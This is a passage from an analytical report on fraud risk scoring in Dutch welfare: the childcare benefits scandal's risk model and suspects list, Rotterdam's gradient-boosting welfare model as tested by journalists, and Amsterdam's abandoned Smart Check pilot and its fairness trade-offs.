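The same lapse costs the poorer family almost three times as much, because it had received more help. Amnesty International found that the office automatically assumed "intent or gross negligence" when an alleged fraudster owed more than €3,000. Parents with that label could not repay in instalments.

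Officials knew of a milder alternative. At meetings in November 2014 and January 2015, the benefits office proposed basing the benefit on what parents had actually paid, perhaps with a fine. This would have produced debts like those in the third row of the table. The Ministry of Social Affairs was considering financing childcare directly, which would have removed the problem. But staff kept applying the rules strictly until October 2019.

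### From preventing debts to fighting fraud

The office had a good reason to check applications before payment, since this could spare families from debt. Until 2010 it had put paying on time ahead of checking whether people were entitled to the money, and many families later faced debts for advances they should never have received. The office's own later study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Dienst Toeslagen, 2024), describes the model's purpose as both protecting applicants from mistakes and preventing improper use.

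By the summer of 2010, managers were talking about systematic fraud. The office already had a selection rule called "high benefit, high risk", developed by the tax authority for sales tax, which picked out anyone claiming more than €20,000 a year. In childcare benefit, where the largest payments go to parents with low incomes and high childcare costs, the rule selected the poorest families. A memo from July 2010 proposed scoring these cases further. In its example, an applicant would get 10 points for a foreign nationality, 30 for being Nigerian or Dominican and 5 for being a single parent, and would lose 50 for having assets. Under the office's supervision plan for 2011, staff would put more emphasis on fraud and question people less often beforehand, so more of them would have to object afterwards.

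In 2012 the benefits office began looking for a way to assess applications before the first payment, and chose the consultancy Deloitte to help. On 16 April 2013 its managers agreed to develop a risk model as a pilot. Five days later the television programme *Brandpunt* reported on benefit fraud by people from Bulgaria. Dutch News reported that criminal gangs had allegedly brought people to the Netherlands to register as residents and claim healthcare and housing benefits. On 25 April the head of the tax authority and two managers from the benefits office decided to speed up the model. Staff and consultants developed, tested and launched it between 27 and 30 April, over the weekend of the king's coronation.

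The model also covered applications for childcare benefit, although that benefit was not at the centre of the Bulgarian case and a parent who miscalculated her childcare hours had little in common with a gang that registered false residents. The Tweede Kamer inquiry concluded that the model was originally meant to find applications with a higher chance of error, and that in practice the office mixed up error and fraud. Nobody had written a functional design, which could have settled which of the two the model was meant to find. The office carried out no data protection assessment, which Deloitte assumed was the office's responsibility.

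The tax authority was also under pressure to recover money. Amnesty International, citing the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal in 2020, reports that the authority had to show that its data-driven methods, including the model, brought in enough from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of those methods. According to the 2024 inquiry, budget cuts led benefit agencies more generally to rely on "business cases", and the proceeds from reclaiming wrongly paid benefits encouraged them to look for more fraud, even where there was none.

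The all-or-nothing rule made such a business case much easier to meet. In the example of the low-income family above, an unpaid €100 was worth €14,400 to the office under the rule and €96 without it. If a check cost €150, it would lose money even when it found an error worth €96, but at €14,400 checks would cover their cost if slightly more than one in a hundred found such an error. An office that had to cover its costs therefore had a financial reason to keep the rule.

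### How the model learned

State secretary Alexandra van Huffelen explained in a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (2021), how the model worked. Analysts and enforcement staff used their experience to choose indicators, such as income or the number of people registered at an address. They gave the model examples of applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and it calculated which indicators and cut-off values best separated the two. The model weighed indicators in combination. For example, it linked the number of people registered at an address to the number of children living there, because two people might be a parent and child or two adults with no child to claim for.

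Each month, before benefits went out, the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones. Staff reviewed as many of the highest-scoring cases as they had capacity for. They asked each family for evidence and decided themselves whether to pay. A family with a new application received nothing until the check was over.

The model was trained to predict whether an application was incorrect, using officials' decisions as labels. Under the strict rules, officials treated a whole application as unjustified if the parent had left a small part of the contribution unpaid. That parent received the same label as someone who had invented a child, so even a perfect model would have learned to flag both.

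Some labels may have recorded little more than a failure to answer a letter. Dienst Toeslagen later examined 100 childcare cases in which staff had stopped the benefit after the model selected the application. It had sent 92 of those families a request for information, and 88 did not reply or replied incompletely. By law the office then had to send a reminder and wait before stopping the benefit, but it sent only six reminders. If staff entered such cases as incorrect applications, the model was partly learning to predict who would fail to complete the paperwork. Robodebt had likewise assigned debts to people who did not reply.

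The suspects list also supplied training examples for the model. When staff built the model in 2013, they trained it partly on checked cases from the predecessor of the tax authority's fraud register. While it was in use, they also trained it on the results of checks on people on the list. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (2025), call this a runaway feedback loop. Being on the list led to more checks, checks under strict rules produced more findings, and training on those findings led the models to look for similar people. Drawing on an earlier PwC investigation, they put the average stay on the list at 4.8 years.

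How often the office retrained the model is unclear. Van Huffelen told parliament that staff regularly added new examples and that the weights kept changing. Deloitte warned in a 2016 presentation that the office was not training the model regularly, and that staff did not understand risk scores and were using them for more and more purposes. The ministry gave the 2024 inquiry only two training databases, from 2014 and 2019, and no results from the model's runs. The inquiry could not reconstruct how the model had worked.

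### Nationality and low income

One indicator was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. Non-Dutch residents with a valid residence permit can receive the benefit, so the indicator did not test entitlement. The government argued to Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this because a score that depends on whether someone is Dutch depends on nationality. Another indicator was the age of a person's citizen service number. Someone born in the Netherlands normally has a number as old as they are, so a newer number suggests that the person immigrated.

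Income was itself an indicator. In November 2019 an advisory committee asked for an overview of the 1,000 highest childcare scores in one month of that year. The Tweede Kamer report gives the results, from which the figures for people without Dutch nationality can be calculated by subtraction.

| Childcare benefit applicants, 2019 | Highest scores | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
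| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| No Dutch nationality | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Living in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| At least 200 hours of childcare | 34.7% | 1.2% |

A high score did not always lead to a check, because staff skipped applications that had not changed or that they had checked recently. The government also attributed part of the pattern to people on low incomes receiving the largest benefits, but accepted that it could not rule out bias.

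The data protection authority established that the model used nationality for childcare benefit until October 2018, but the table shows that people without Dutch nationality were still heavily overrepresented among the highest scores in 2019. The age of the citizen service number may explain some of this, as may income and city. Removing nationality from the model would therefore have left much of the pattern in place. The difference in income was even larger, which follows fairly directly from looking for errors in a benefit that pays most to people with little money. Nobody had tested beforehand whether the indicators predicted error or misuse, so the office could not show that the unequal selection served even its own purpose.

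### The suspects list

The tax authority launched a new fraud register in November 2013 and moved the records of about 100,000 people from the old one. A record could begin with a tip from a neighbour, and staff did not routinely verify what they entered. The register listed confirmed fraudsters together with people nobody had investigated and people whom an investigation had cleared. About 4,500 employees had access. By 2019 the benefits office had registered 9,084 people, and other parts of the tax authority had registered many more.

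The fraud team put about half of these people on the suspects list, officially the "monitoring list". The ministry could not explain why it chose some people and not others. Staff then reviewed every application from the people on the list by hand, for years, under the same strict rules.

Enbergs and colleagues describe a box marked "1x1", which meant that a case needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre believed it meant proven fraud and refused the people concerned a personal payment plan for their debts.

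### What links the model to the harm

According to the benefits office, which has published the best figures, the model selected almost 93,000 applications for checks, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases. The model performed well by the office's own measure, but that measure included families who had failed to answer a letter or had made a small mistake.

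These applications came from more than 80,000 people. By January 2024 the government had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the scandal, roughly one in eight of the 44,000 people it eventually compensated. The two figures have different dates, so the comparison is rough, but most recognised victims do not seem to have been selected by the model.

For its 2024 study, the office compared 1,200 applications selected by the model with 1,200 that staff had checked for other reasons. Two outside professors reviewed the method. The office found no sign that families selected by the model received harsher treatment. In the childcare sample, 146 of 500 model cases and 145 of 500 comparison cases involved someone the government had recognised as a victim, excluding a group chosen because its members were already recognised victims. However, staff more often marked the model's cases for manual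 review of any later applications, doing so in 233 of 600 childcare cases, compared with 186 in the comparison group.

The study only compares families selected by the model with families selected by another route, mainly the "high benefit, high risk" rule. It does not compare them with families that neither route selected, who might have kept their benefits. The office stated that it did not judge whether the model was right to select anyone, and the comparison group for housing benefit turned out to be unsuitable. The results are consistent with the all-or-nothing rule causing most of the harm and the model helping to determine which families it affected.

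Some of the worst cases began with a tax authority team that looked for childminding agencies it suspected of organising fraud. The benefits office then stopped the benefits of the agencies' customers. In one such operation, on 1 September 2014, it stopped payments and told parents to come and prove they were entitled to them. Staff also searched by nationality. Amnesty International reports that after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, staff investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. An official selected these applicants with a database query, without any learning algorithm.

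The model had some connection to these operations. In 2021 Van Huffelen told parliament that the team investigating agencies had not used it. In April 2022 her successor corrected this, saying that staff had added risk scores to fraud signals and that people involved in those investigations could see them. The office had also agreed in 2018 to supply indicators based on its scores to SyRI, a separate fraud detection system that a court later struck down. PwC found in 2023 that sharing scores with partner organisations had not directly led to corrections or stopped benefits.

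### Parents, courts and the ombudsman

The official who reviewed a high-scoring application could not see why the model had given it a high score. Parents who asked which document was missing or what they had got wrong often received no answer. The tax authority did not tell people they were in the fraud register, even when they asked to see their data, so they could not contest the entry.

Parents could object to a decision about their benefit. In the office's sample of childcare cases selected by the model, 67 of 600 families objected or asked for a review, and 46 of those 67 at least partly succeeded. As with Robodebt, though, each success settled only that family's case.

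The Council of State could have changed the rule for everyone, but for years it kept approving all-or-nothing recovery, even after the disastrous consequences had become known. In March 2017 it ruled that the benefits office could not stop a benefit merely because it suspected misuse, and had to suspend it instead. The ruling did not change the size of the debts. Deanna Amato could defeat Robodebt because averaging conflicted with Australian law, whereas the Council of State accepted the Dutch tax authority's harsh reading of the law. The court apologised to parents in 2021.

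The National Ombudsman warned in early 2015 that stopped payments and slow decisions were disrupting low-income households. In March 2017 the benefits office's technical coordinator wrote its managers a memo about the case of 232 families affected by the September 2014 operation, but the memo led to no change in fraud policy. That August the Ombudsman found that the office had been disproportionately harsh to these families and recommended compensation. Nobody who had raised objections by then, inside or outside the office, had the authority to change the policy.

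### The data protection authority

The data protection authority could impose penalties. In July 2020 it concluded that the benefits office had broken privacy law by keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, using nationality in the risk model, and searching by nationality for organised fraud. It called the last two practices discriminatory. In November 2021 it fined the minister of finance €2.75 million. The benefits office had permanently stopped using the model in July 2020 because the model did not comply with European data protection law.

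The data protection authority investigated the use of personal data, which the law requires to be necessary for a given purpose. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, told the 2024 inquiry that a risk model may distinguish between people if there is an objective justification, and that there was none in this case. The authority could therefore condemn the use of nationality without deciding whether searching for small errors was a good purpose, or whether a family should lose €14,400 over €100. An office could have deleted all its nationality data and continued both practices.

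### The parliamentary inquiries

Parliament had the widest power to question the objective, because it made the law and could demand documents and testimony, but it used that power late. The first committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The ministry published the model at parliament's request in November 2021, two years after it was last run.

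The second inquiry held 40 public hearings in 2023 and reported in February 2024. It concluded that all three branches of the state had failed. The cabinet and parliament had made and kept bad laws, the agencies had acted unlawfully, and the courts had not protected people although they knew of the harm. The inquiry committee, itself part of the Tweede Kamer, found that the chamber's members had approved the rules, failed to repair them and, together with journalists, pushed for tougher action on fraud. After the Bulgarian case, few in parliament would have wanted to ask whether the benefits office was looking too hard for fraud. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) groups the case with Robodebt and scandals in Norway and Michigan, where weak control by parliaments and courts also allowed unlawful enforcement to continue.

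According to the Dutch House of Representatives' English summary, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) recommends abolishing the benefits system, no longer treating mistakes as fraud, testing laws against the constitution, and moving the administrative court out of the Council of State. The first two would change the purpose of enforcement, which a better model or a stricter privacy review could not do while the law still punished mistakes as fraud.

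### Compensation and the 2026 figures

Estimates of the number of victims depend on what counts as harm. Bouwmeester gives an estimate of 26,000 people whom the tax authority wrongly labelled as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused. It had at first expected several thousand victims, but by June 2021 some 42,000 parents had come forward, and 19,000 of them had been paid.

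In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated may not have been victims. The NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the report, which relied on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos. In the disputed cases, the government recognised parents as victims because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their benefit without sending a letter, leaving them no chance to respond. Officials had warned from the beginning that records showed letters to many of these parents. According to the sources, senior officials and politicians blocked the use of those records because they feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again. The Government Audit Service concluded earlier in 2026 that there was no doubt about the records' accuracy. The ministry did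 not explicitly deny NRC's findings but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file.

If NRC is right, about 24,000 parents remain after excluding those compensated without cause, and 44,000 should no longer be used as the number of people the office wronged. The figures connecting the model to recognised victims also become less certain, because some of the 5,500 may have been compensated without cause. The compensation scheme also relied on a proxy, treating a missing letter as a sign of unfair treatment. Once again, officials who questioned the proxy found that their superiors did not want to know.

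The findings on nationality and the effect of the all-or-nothing rule on the families it was applied to do not depend on the number of victims. A letter in the records does not prove that a parent had a fair chance to respond. Dienst Toeslagen acknowledged in 2024 that in some of its procedures it had stopped the benefit at the same time as it sent the reminder, although the law required it to wait.

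### Risk selection after the scandal

The benefits office says it will never use the old model again except for research. It still considers risk selection necessary because it cannot review every application by hand. By December 2024 it was running a second pilot of a new model for housing benefit, and it planned to use data from the pilot to complete the human rights and data protection assessments.

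In May 2026, a subcommittee of a Dutch State Commission called for an end to the government's current uses of data-driven profiling and for limits on any further use. Sennay Ghebreab, interviewed for the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), said profiling by public bodies had increased in recent years, even though it had led to discrimination against large groups in several cases.

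## Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Dutch municipalities pay social assistance, a minimum income for people with no other means of support, and they decide which applicants and recipients to investigate. Rotterdam used a trained model for this from 2017 to 2021. Amsterdam spent several years developing a model that it hoped would avoid the discrimination of earlier Dutch systems, tested it on real applications in 2023 and then abandoned it. Outsiders know far more about these two models than about the one used for childcare benefit, because both cities gave journalists the models themselves.

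### What Rotterdam's model predicted

About 30,000 people receive social assistance in Rotterdam. In August 2016 the city began developing a risk model with the consultancy Accenture and a local university of applied sciences. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the project team wrote that it wanted the city to pay less to people who were not entitled to the money, and enforcement staff to catch more fraudsters while bothering fewer people who followed the rules. The team calculated that the model could save about €2 million a year if staff used it to choose 3,000 people for review, half their annual target for reviews.

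Although the project had "benefit fraud" in its name, the team chose to predict "unlawfulness", meaning that a person received more than they were entitled to, because the files did not always show whether someone had acted on purpose. A past case got this label if the investigation had led the city to reclaim money, end the benefit or adjust it. Someone who had forgotten to report a new flatmate could therefore have the same label as someone who had hidden a job for years. The team considered predicting different kinds of unlawfulness separately, or taking the expected repayment into account, but that would have required more data and a more complex model. The labelling rule also did not specify whether an adjustment had to be a decrease, so a person whose benefit went up after a check would apparently have received the label too.

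In 2023 the city told Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, that it wanted to prevent people from receiving "too much or too little income for too long". The definition the team had written five years earlier covered only people who received too much.

The version Rotterdam used in 2020 and 2021 was a gradient boosting machine, a model made up of many decision trees. Each tree consisted of up to nine questions about a person, such as whether the person was a woman, and the answers determined a number. The model had 500 trees, built one after another so that each corrected some of the errors of the trees before it. The software combined the 500 numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1.

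The model used 315 variables. They included age, sex and neighbourhood, but also how long someone's last relationship had lasted, how often they had emailed the city, whether they played sports, and what caseworkers thought of their appearance or their ability to persuade others. The city retrained the model every year, ranked all recipients by score and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people at the top. Some people only had to show bank statements or proof of address. Others received home visits, during which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead the city to cut or end a benefit, or to demand large repayments.

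### What past investigations taught the model

As with the childcare model, labels existed only for people whom officials had already chosen to investigate. Nearly all of Rotterdam's investigations had begun with a signal, such as a tip from the public or a report of wages. About half the people in the training data had the label "unlawful", compared with about 21% of recipients whom the city investigated at random. The model thus learned to distinguish people the city had caught from others it had investigated, and the city then applied it to all recipients.

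An early version of the model rated people living in Suriname or in Breda, another Dutch city, as unusually likely to be receiving benefits unlawfully. The correlation was real but useless for finding new cases, because officials had entered these addresses only after an investigation uncovered them. The team then wrote a script, named Tardis, that retrieved each file as it stood just before the investigation. This removed the later information, but the training data still consisted of people whom someone had selected for investigation.

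In 2017 the city tested the model on real recipients. Investigators reviewed 151 people with high scores and 101 chosen at random, without knowing who was in which group. The project report also gives results for earlier selections, which staff had made using simple profiles based on sex and living arrangements.

| How Rotterdam selected people | People reviewed | Benefit ended | Benefit ended or money reclaimed |
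|---|---|---|---|
| High risk score (2017 pilot) | 151 | 22.5% | 40.4% |
| At random (2017 pilot) | 101 | 8.9% | 30.7% |
| At random (earlier sample) | 771 | 12.6% | 24.3% |
| Profile: men living alone | 3,957 | 18.8% | 27.2% |
| Profile: men living with others | 2,401 | 23.5% | 25.8% |
| Profile: women living with others | 1,013 | 20.4% | 25.0% |

The team had set the total in the last column as its test. The difference between the two pilot groups on that measure could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.13), but the team declared the pilot a success. The difference in benefits ended was much less likely to be due to chance. About 60% of the people with high scores kept their benefit and had nothing to repay.

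All 151 people with high scores already appeared in the city's fraud records, some only because of a single report, compared with 31% of the random group. In this version, the most important variables mostly recorded dealings with the municipality. People with high scores had more appointments in the past year and almost twice as many contacts about documents. The team warned that people once suspected would find it hard to escape suspicion, that groups the city had never looked at would remain overlooked, and that the model could reinforce its own choices. The suspects list in the childcare case had the same effect.

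The team also found that 8% of the people with high scores had left social assistance for work or study before anyone could investigate them, compared with 3% of the random group. It suspected that frequent contact with the city often preceded either a job or a fraud finding, and that the model had learned only the link to fraud. If so, the city was about to investigate some people who were moving towards work, the outcome it most wanted. More accurate labels would not have solved this, because the target did not include leaving for work. The team proposed predicting that as well. The enforcement department was interested in such extensions but said the time was not right.

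### How journalists tested the model

Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how journalists sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code, along with the list of variables, its own evaluations and its handbook for data scientists. It later handed over the model file, which anyone can use to calculate scores, when it faced a possible court case.

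Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead. The city accidentally included the underlying records, without names or postcodes, in the file with the charts. It asked the journalists to delete the data, but they kept it for their analysis.

They ran two kinds of test. In the first, they scored the people in the training data and counted how many from each group were among the highest-scoring 10%. In the second, they made copies of the data that differed in only one characteristic. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other. Any difference in scores between the copies had to come from the model's use of that characteristic.

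By the second method, the model put women in the high-risk group 1.25 times as often as men, and people with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch. Parents were heavily overrepresented in the real data, but having a child made only a small difference on its own, so most of their overrepresentation came from other characteristics that parents shared. Combinations of characteristics had larger effects. When the journalists gave everyone the characteristics of a migrant mother with money problems, the model flagged them more than five times as often as when it scored everyone as a single Dutch man.

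Age had by far the largest influence on the model's scores, and younger people scored higher. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have had about 880.

According to Rotterdam's internal documents, the model performed 50% better than random selection. If one recipient in five has some irregularity, the model would find one in about three of every ten people called in. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the results for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing", which is harsher than the city's figure but consistent with the model's other performance data.

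The journalists did not have the labels, so they could not check whether women with a given score had irregularities as often as men with the same score. A higher score for one group does not prove that the model overestimated that group's risk. Equal rates in the labels would not have ruled out overestimation either, because officials' earlier choices of whom to investigate had shaped the labels.

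### The local audit and the city's reply

Rotterdam's audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, which examines the city's policy for the municipal council, had criticised the model almost two years before the journalists published. In its April 2021 report, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), the office found that nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms and that the city had no complete list of them. Nobody could trace how the developers of the fraud model had settled ethical questions. Recipients could not find out what part the model had played in an invitation to a review. The office also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy for ethnic background and bias the results, and found that the city had done too little to prevent this.

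The city accepted all six recommendations but defended the model. According to the state secretary for the interior's answers in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021), Rotterdam maintained that the model estimated the risk of fraud rather than detecting it. The city also pointed to an earlier internal audit, which had concluded that the developers had thought carefully about avoiding bias and had left out protected characteristics such as nationality. The model did, however, use sex and age. Two members of parliament asked the state secretary to halt the project at once. He replied that municipalities were themselves responsible for obeying the law.

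Rotterdam's audit office mostly found fault with how the city managed and explained its model. Four days after the audit appeared, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) wrote to the municipal council. They asked the city to suspend risk profiling until it was clear whether it could be lawful, and to have its staff help people on social assistance with their paperwork instead of profiling them.

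Rotterdam suspended the model in mid-2021. The city later said its own assessments had found bias that it could not remove, even after changing the selection of variables four times. The model's code included a script for testing whether it selected some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used the script. In July 2021 the city responded to the audit with a plan for governing high-risk algorithms, which included an advisory board and impact assessments (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021).

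The audit office came closer to examining the choice of objective in 2024, when the municipal council asked for a second investigation. The office's director, Marjolein van Asselt, told the council that officials were still making value judgments that belonged to politicians, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*. Rotterdam had set up a governance structure without first having politicians decide what it should allow.

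A committee of academics, ombudsman staff and a local politician, convened by the non-profit Algorithm Audit, also used Rotterdam's model as a test case. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), the committee argues that which variables are acceptable depends on the purpose of the review, so a city has to know that purpose before it can judge whether its selection is fair. Low literacy, for example, may well predict mistakes on a form, and a city could reasonably use it to find people who need help with their application. If the review is a strict and stressful check, the committee considers the same variable unacceptable, because it exposes people to suspicion for something closely connected with their origin.

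### Why Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam started designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, is the fullest account. The city's reasons were partly humane. A caseworker screened every application for social assistance and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home, often delaying the first payment. Investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said this could mean the city had "wrongly harassed people".

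Smart Check was supposed to send fewer applicants to the investigators and find errors in a larger share of those it sent. Because it screened applications before payment, it could also prevent debts. The city predicted it would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. Unlike Rotterdam, Amsterdam had made reducing the number of investigations an explicit goal.

Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model in which staff can see how much each characteristic added to a score. The model used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers excluded sex, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they could stand in for ethnic background. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

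The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and used "worth investigating" as its target variable. It admitted that this label was open to interpretation. More than half the training cases had the label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

Lighthouse Reports obtained Smart Check's results by group because Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests on its own data and sent them the totals. The results for the first version show why the city had to choose a definition of fairness.

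| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated people without Dutch nationality worse on the first three measures but Dutch people worse on the fourth, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake.

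The city could not have made all four rows equal. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others were not worth investigating. If the city had brought the second row down to 13.7% for both groups, the third row would have stayed at 25.9% for Dutch applicants but would have been 34% for the others (13.7 divided by 40.3). As long as the groups differ in this way and the model wrongly flags anyone, at least one row will be unequal.

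Amsterdam chose the second row because it reasoned that an unnecessary investigation harms the applicant and that the city should spread this burden evenly. It rejected the fourth row, which it considered a measure of efficiency. Most agencies do not make such a considered choice. The choice also required the city to recognise the harm of a false flag, which the invented agency in the first section had set at zero.

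In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of past applications and had experts recheck those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. To correct this, the data scientists gave training cases worth investigating less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the applicant had a Western one. They did the reverse for cases not worth investigating.

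In testing, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The difference between parents and other applicants grew, but the city had not checked for that. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the correction might still leave some groups worse off, such as women with a migration background.

### The pilot and its cancellation

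The city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications in mid-2023. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| First version of the model | Not Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It therefore failed on fairness and on the city's own goal of fewer and better investigations.

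Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. The training data contained far more cases worth investigating than the city would meet in practice, so the scores were too high. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. It is less clear why the bias changed direction. Some of the change may have been due to chance, because there were so few applications.

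Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed the algorithm was heavily biased. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte.

Amsterdam lists Smart Check as out of use in *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the Algorithm Register. In the entry, updated in September 2025, the city still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

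### The welfare recipients' objection

Before the pilot, Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and Deloitte, and all three approved the project. The city did not get approval from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives.

City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. In response to its comments, they used fewer variables and dropped age, but the council stopped taking part after two more meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that running every applicant through the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council raised this objection two months before the city first tested for bias, and even an unbiased model would not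 have resolved it.

Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, said the council had distrusted the plan from the start, partly because of the risk of discrimination. But she and other advocates thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They wanted it to address benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living, the duty to document every change in a recipient's life, and the distrust recipients felt from officials.

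The 3% figure covers only fraud, while Smart Check was looking for any application worth investigating, so the figure is not decisive. The city could reply that an honest mistake can also leave someone with a debt, and that catching it early helps them. This is a good argument for checking applications, though it depends on what staff do when they find a mistake. Offering help to every applicant with a complicated form would serve the same purpose without a fraud investigator.

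De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because he thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He was probably right that no technical change would have persuaded them, because they objected to the project's purpose, but that does not make their objection less reasonable. The city had asked for their views on a project it had already decided to pursue, and they had no power to stop it.

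### Whether a fairer model would have settled the matter

Even if the correction had worked and Smart Check had wrongly flagged the same share of every group, the city's measure would not have limited the size of that share, because it only compares groups with one another. The model could have wrongly flagged 2% of each group or 20% and met the measure either way. Among 1,600 applicants, that would be 32 people or 320. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which gave all groups the same chance of a visit but did not by itself justify continuing the visits.

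The number of wrong flags also depends on what the model is meant to find. In Rotterdam, flagging a person who had made a small mistake and had their benefit adjusted counted as correct, but it would have counted as wrong if the city had been looking only for deliberate fraud. A test that compares wrong flags between groups uses the agency's definition of a correct flag, so it cannot show whether that definition is too broad.

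Fairness work had some influence on Amsterdam's objective. In choosing its fairness measure, the city had to discuss the harm of needless investigations, and the search for bias also revealed problems in the old procedure. The committee convened by Algorithm Audit also shows that fairness and the objective can't be fully separated, since the purpose of a review affects which distinctions are fair. But the dependence runs mainly in one direction, because a city that knows the purpose of its reviews can work out which variables it may use, but it can't decide from a list of acceptable variables whether to offer help or look for fraud.

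Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, considers it almost impossible to rule out discrimination in an algorithm. She would rather address the deeper causes of discrimination than optimise a model afterwards, and suggests it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

Evidence of bias stopped the models in both cities after objections to their purpose had not. Rotterdam suspended its system because it could not remove the bias, and Groot Wassink gave bias as his reason for ending Smart Check. The union and the Participation Council may have added to the pressure, but neither city said that its model had the wrong objective.

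### Biased caseworkers

Some people who worked on Smart Check thought the city was wrong to end it. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that the city had gone back to its caseworkers, who were biased too. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials, given that nobody had systematically tried to correct the officials' bias.

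The evidence supports their factual claims. Before the pilot, Amsterdam examined its caseworkers' decisions and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch people more often than others. The pilot added little evidence because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. In Rotterdam, staff had openly selected people by sex and living arrangements. Of the cases selected this way, 25–27% ended in a stopped benefit or a repayment, hardly more than the 24% in the larger random sample. El Aazani and colleagues warn that profiles written by experts can discriminate just as a model can, and recommend continuous random sampling to check both.

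This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to replace a model with caseworkers for the sake of fairness, but a weaker one to the Participation Council. When reporters asked Van der Vliet about discrimination in the existing system, she answered that the council had always said it was discriminatory. She objected to the job itself, whether caseworkers or a model did it. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare procedures but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when the joint investigation was published.

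De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to social assistance but had not applied. Such a system could use much of the same data and would have many of the same problems with bias, but a mistaken flag would lead to an unnecessary offer of help.

It is not obvious who in Amsterdam could have made that change. Members of the elected city council learned about Smart Check after years of development, in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide. She thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as what kind of profiling the city considered justified. The city said it had tried for years to avoid punishing people for mistakes but had reached the limits of its powers, because national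 law "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish".

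## The risk score of France's family benefits agency

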